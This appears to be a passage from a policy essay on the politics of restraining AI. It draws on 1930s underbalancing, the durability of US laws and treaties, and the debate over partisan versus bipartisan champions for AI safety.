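France did rearm, and the left did much of it. In September 1936 Blum's government approved a programme of 14 billion francs, when the army had asked for 9 billion. This counts against blaming French weakness on the Popular Front, and it suggests that a bitterly divided country can still spend heavily on defence. France also declared war in 1939. The historian Ernest May argued that the Allied forces were strong enough to win in 1940 and lost mainly because their commanders misjudged where the Germans would attack. If he is right, the defeat is weak evidence about how united France was in the years before it.

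Other countries limited what France could do. French governments were afraid of alienating Britain, which until 1938 planned to send few troops to a war on the continent. When British and French officers negotiated in Moscow in August 1939, Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory. Even a united France could not have removed that obstacle. A coalition against Germany needed several governments to agree, and each had its own reasons to hesitate.

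Governments can also underreact when they are not divided at home. Christensen and Snyder attribute much of the Allies' behaviour in the 1930s to the belief that defence was easier than attack. A country that thinks its neighbour can defend itself alone has an incentive to leave the fighting to that neighbour, a tactic known as buck-passing. A government would do the same with AI if it left the problem to other governments or to companies because it expected them to keep AI under control.

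Schweller's definition of underbalancing also relies on hindsight. It counts a case only if the aggressor could not have been appeased and the state's own efforts were essential to stopping it. People in 1936 could not be sure of either. Stangler doubts that Schweller fully answers this objection, although Schweller acknowledges that intentions are hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who opposed rearmament in 1936 may have been protecting his party, or he may have honestly objected because he remembered the arms race before the First World War. A future historian of an AI catastrophe could just as easily mistake reasonable doubt for partisanship.

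Schweller's theory needs adjusting to apply to AI. States balance against a threat by gathering more power, but building more powerful AI in response to AI danger could make the danger worse. Restraining AI takes fewer soldiers and less tax money than rearmament, so his conditions for raising resources probably matter less. His conditions for agreement among leaders matter at least as much, because leaders must restrain an industry that some of them depend on for economic growth and campaign money.

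### Which actions need which agreement

The number of people who must agree varies greatly between the measures that could restrain AI.

| Action | Whose agreement it needs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company decision | The company's managers or board | The same people |
| Executive order | The president, acting within existing law | A court, Congress or the next president |
| Budget law | Majorities of the House and Senate, and the president | Later majorities and a later president |
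| Ordinary statute | A House majority, 60 senators in practice, and the president | A later Congress with similar support |
| Treaty | The president, two-thirds of senators voting, and the other country | Often the president alone, by withdrawing |
| Joint US–China measure | Both countries' leaders, and the Senate if it is a treaty | Either country |

A company can stop developing a model without anyone's permission, but its competitors can continue. A president can bind the whole industry by executive order, as far as existing law allows, without the opposing party's agreement. However, that party can revoke the order if it wins the next presidential election. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

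An ordinary statute usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because that many must vote to end debate. Democrats will have at least 56 from January 2027, so if they stay united, they will need at most four Republicans, which is far less than agreement between the parties. But overriding a veto by Trump could take as many as 11 Republicans in the Senate alone.

Party loyalty can make a bill much more likely to pass than to survive a veto. Suppose all 56 Democratic senators support a bill to restrain AI, and each of the 44 Republicans has an independent 10% chance of joining them. The bill would get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster about 65% of the time, but the 67 needed to override a veto by Trump only about 0.3% of the time.

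Now suppose that the Republicans all follow Trump, who has a 10% chance of changing his mind. The bill then has a 10% chance of becoming law, which is low but about 30 times the chance that independent senators would override him. Party discipline makes it harder to win over individual members, but it also allows one person to bring over the whole party.

Treaties need two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all of them do. In 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests received only 48 votes. In 2010 the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, passed 71 to 26 with 13 Republicans in favor. But broad support at the start does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The Senate approved a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles 93 to 5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

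A joint measure with China doesn't necessarily need Senate approval. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that AI should not control major military actions on its own, and neither needed a vote to do so. If both leaders feared the same AI system, they could agree to stop work on it while their citizens were still arguing about whether it was dangerous. Partisan division would become a bigger obstacle afterwards, when the president had to make American companies comply and the next president had to decide whether to continue.

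### How long one party's climate law lasted

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was the largest climate law the United States had ever passed. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and other support for clean energy. No Republican in Congress voted for it. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. Democrats didn't need 60 votes in the Senate because it was a budget law.

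Republicans used the same procedure to cut the law back in July 2025, less than three years after it passed. The Senate again split 50–50, and this time Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. Under the new law, the tax credit for buying an electric car ended that September, and most new wind and solar projects had only a short time to qualify for support.

Supporters had hoped that the energy credits would survive because much of the new investment went to Republican districts. These local benefits did persuade some members to object, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote a letter defending the credits. But when their own president's main bill reached its final vote in July, only two House Republicans opposed it.

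The cuts left credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture in place longer than those for wind and solar. Nuclear power and carbon capture already had Republican supporters, so the parts of the law with bipartisan support did better, although cost and lobbying probably mattered too.

A climate measure of the same year had bipartisan support from the beginning. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American manufacturers backed it because they expected to sell the replacements. Republicans who would not vote for a broad climate law could support this narrower measure because it helped domestic industry.

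A law passed by one party can survive the other party's return to power. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, in 2010. When Republicans controlled both houses in 2017, their attempt to repeal much of it failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Millions of people had gained insurance by then and knew what they would lose. Cross-party support isn't permanent either. Britain's Climate Change Act passed in 2008 with only a handful of MPs opposed, but in 2025 the leader of the Conservative Party promised to repeal it.

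A limit on AI would have some of the climate law's weaknesses and few of the health law's protections. People who avoid a catastrophe can't tell which law prevented it, so they have no obvious benefit to defend. Repealing a limit would also undo more than ending a subsidy does. A solar farm built in 2024 still produces electricity after its subsidy ends. If Congress repealed a limit on AI, a company could start training a larger system the next day, perhaps on better chips than it had before the limit.

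AI rules might be harder to repeal because Senate rules keep most regulation out of budget laws. A requirement to test AI systems would normally need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal. But a hostile administration could leave such a law in place and barely enforce it. How long a law needs to last also depends on its purpose. Three years of restraint might be enough if researchers needed that long to learn how to control a particular system, but it would be of little use against a danger that lasted for decades.

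### The dispute over partisan champions

People who want stronger protection from AI disagree about whether to accept help from only one party. The cautious side would still engage in politics to win laws and treaties, but it wants supporters in both parties, different arguments for different voters, and silence from AI safety advocates on unrelated disputes such as immigration or housing. It fears that once one party sees AI safety as the other party's cause, its politicians will oppose even measures they would otherwise have accepted. Companies that dislike regulation would have good reason to encourage this.

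In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) thinks it is a mistake to fear that Republicans will turn against AI safety if Democrats take it up, because AI safety, or at least aggressive regulation of AI companies, has become so popular and prominent. He argues that adopting a popular cause makes a politician look better and doesn't make the cause look worse. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, and he supports funding right-wing groups as well as left-wing ones.

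Lovely gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. Biden's border policy was also unpopular, but because people thought it was too loose, and Republican attacks did not make him want to loosen it further. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' licence plates, many people on the right said online that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

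The Trump examples show at most that partisan pressure can change what a president does, not that his supporters changed their minds, which shared recognition would require. But stopping a dangerous project may not require shared recognition if the president has the power to stop it. The online reactions to Sanders are more relevant to whether minds changed, though people who post about surveillance cameras aren't a representative sample of Republicans. Lovely describes his arguments as brief, and he doesn't look for popular causes that partisan champions failed to help.

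In 2013 most Americans, including most Republicans, told pollsters they wanted background checks on more gun sales, and Obama campaigned hard for them. A bill with sponsors in both parties won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Voters who opposed the checks cared more about guns than most supporters did and were more likely to choose candidates based on the issue. AI safety could face the same difficulty, since many voters who think AI might cause extinction don't rank AI among their most important issues.

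Research on leaders' cues partly supports each side. Lovely can point to experiments in which Trump's endorsements hardly moved Democrats, while the cautious side can point to the apparent Republican backlash against Democratic politicians on climate change.

Both sides' expectations fit the two-actor example. Suppose a Democratic champion raises his own party's chance of recognizing the danger from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the Republicans' chance from 0.6 to 0.4. If the parties' judgments are independent, the chance that at least one recognizes the danger rises from 0.84 to 0.94, while the chance that both do stays at 0.36. The champion therefore helps if one party can act alone and makes no difference if both are needed. The chance that both recognize the danger would fall to 0.27 if he lowered the Republicans' chance to 0.3, and would rise to 0.54 if he left it at 0.6.

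The two sides disagree about how prominent the issue should be. The cautious side wants to keep it out of the spotlight and has a good precedent in the hepatitis B vaccine, which caused far less public argument than the HPV vaccine. Lovely wants to make it more prominent because he thinks Trump will act against the industry only if the issue becomes too prominent to ignore. He would use partisan figures to do this, since they have many of the largest audiences. He has the better argument if AI can no longer be kept out of the spotlight, and it probably can't be after an election in which hundreds of Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres.

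The effect on popularity depends largely on which policy the champion supports. Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, so a Democrat who campaigns for safety tests may gain support without driving many Republicans away. Campaigning for a pause is riskier, because Trump voters favoured one by only four points in Politico's September poll and a Democratic champion could easily reverse that lead. Lovely's argument is therefore stronger for regulation than for the freeze on advanced AI development that he also discusses.

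They also seem to have different periods in mind. Lovely is thinking about Trump's remaining two years or so in office, and suggests that Trump may be the only person whose agreement is necessary and sufficient for a freeze. That probably overstates his power, since courts could block an order and China could continue anyway. But if a dangerous system might arrive within those two years, persuading Trump matters more than keeping Republican support through 2035.

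Suppose a partisan campaign has a 30% chance of producing a law that lasts three years, and a slower bipartisan campaign has a 10% chance of producing one that lasts fifteen. If the danger comes in the law's second year, the partisan campaign is three times as likely to have a law in force. If it comes in the tenth year, only the slower campaign's law could still be in force. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have good reason to accept more partisan help than people who expect it later, even if they agree about everything else.

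The cautious strategy keeps more options open, because advocates can accept a partisan champion later but can't easily get rid of a partisan reputation. That advantage shrinks as time runs out or as the parties take sides. Advocates can also combine the two strategies by recruiting champions from both parties at once, as Lovely recommends. But Public First's midterm results suggest that paying for champions in both parties doesn't guarantee getting them.
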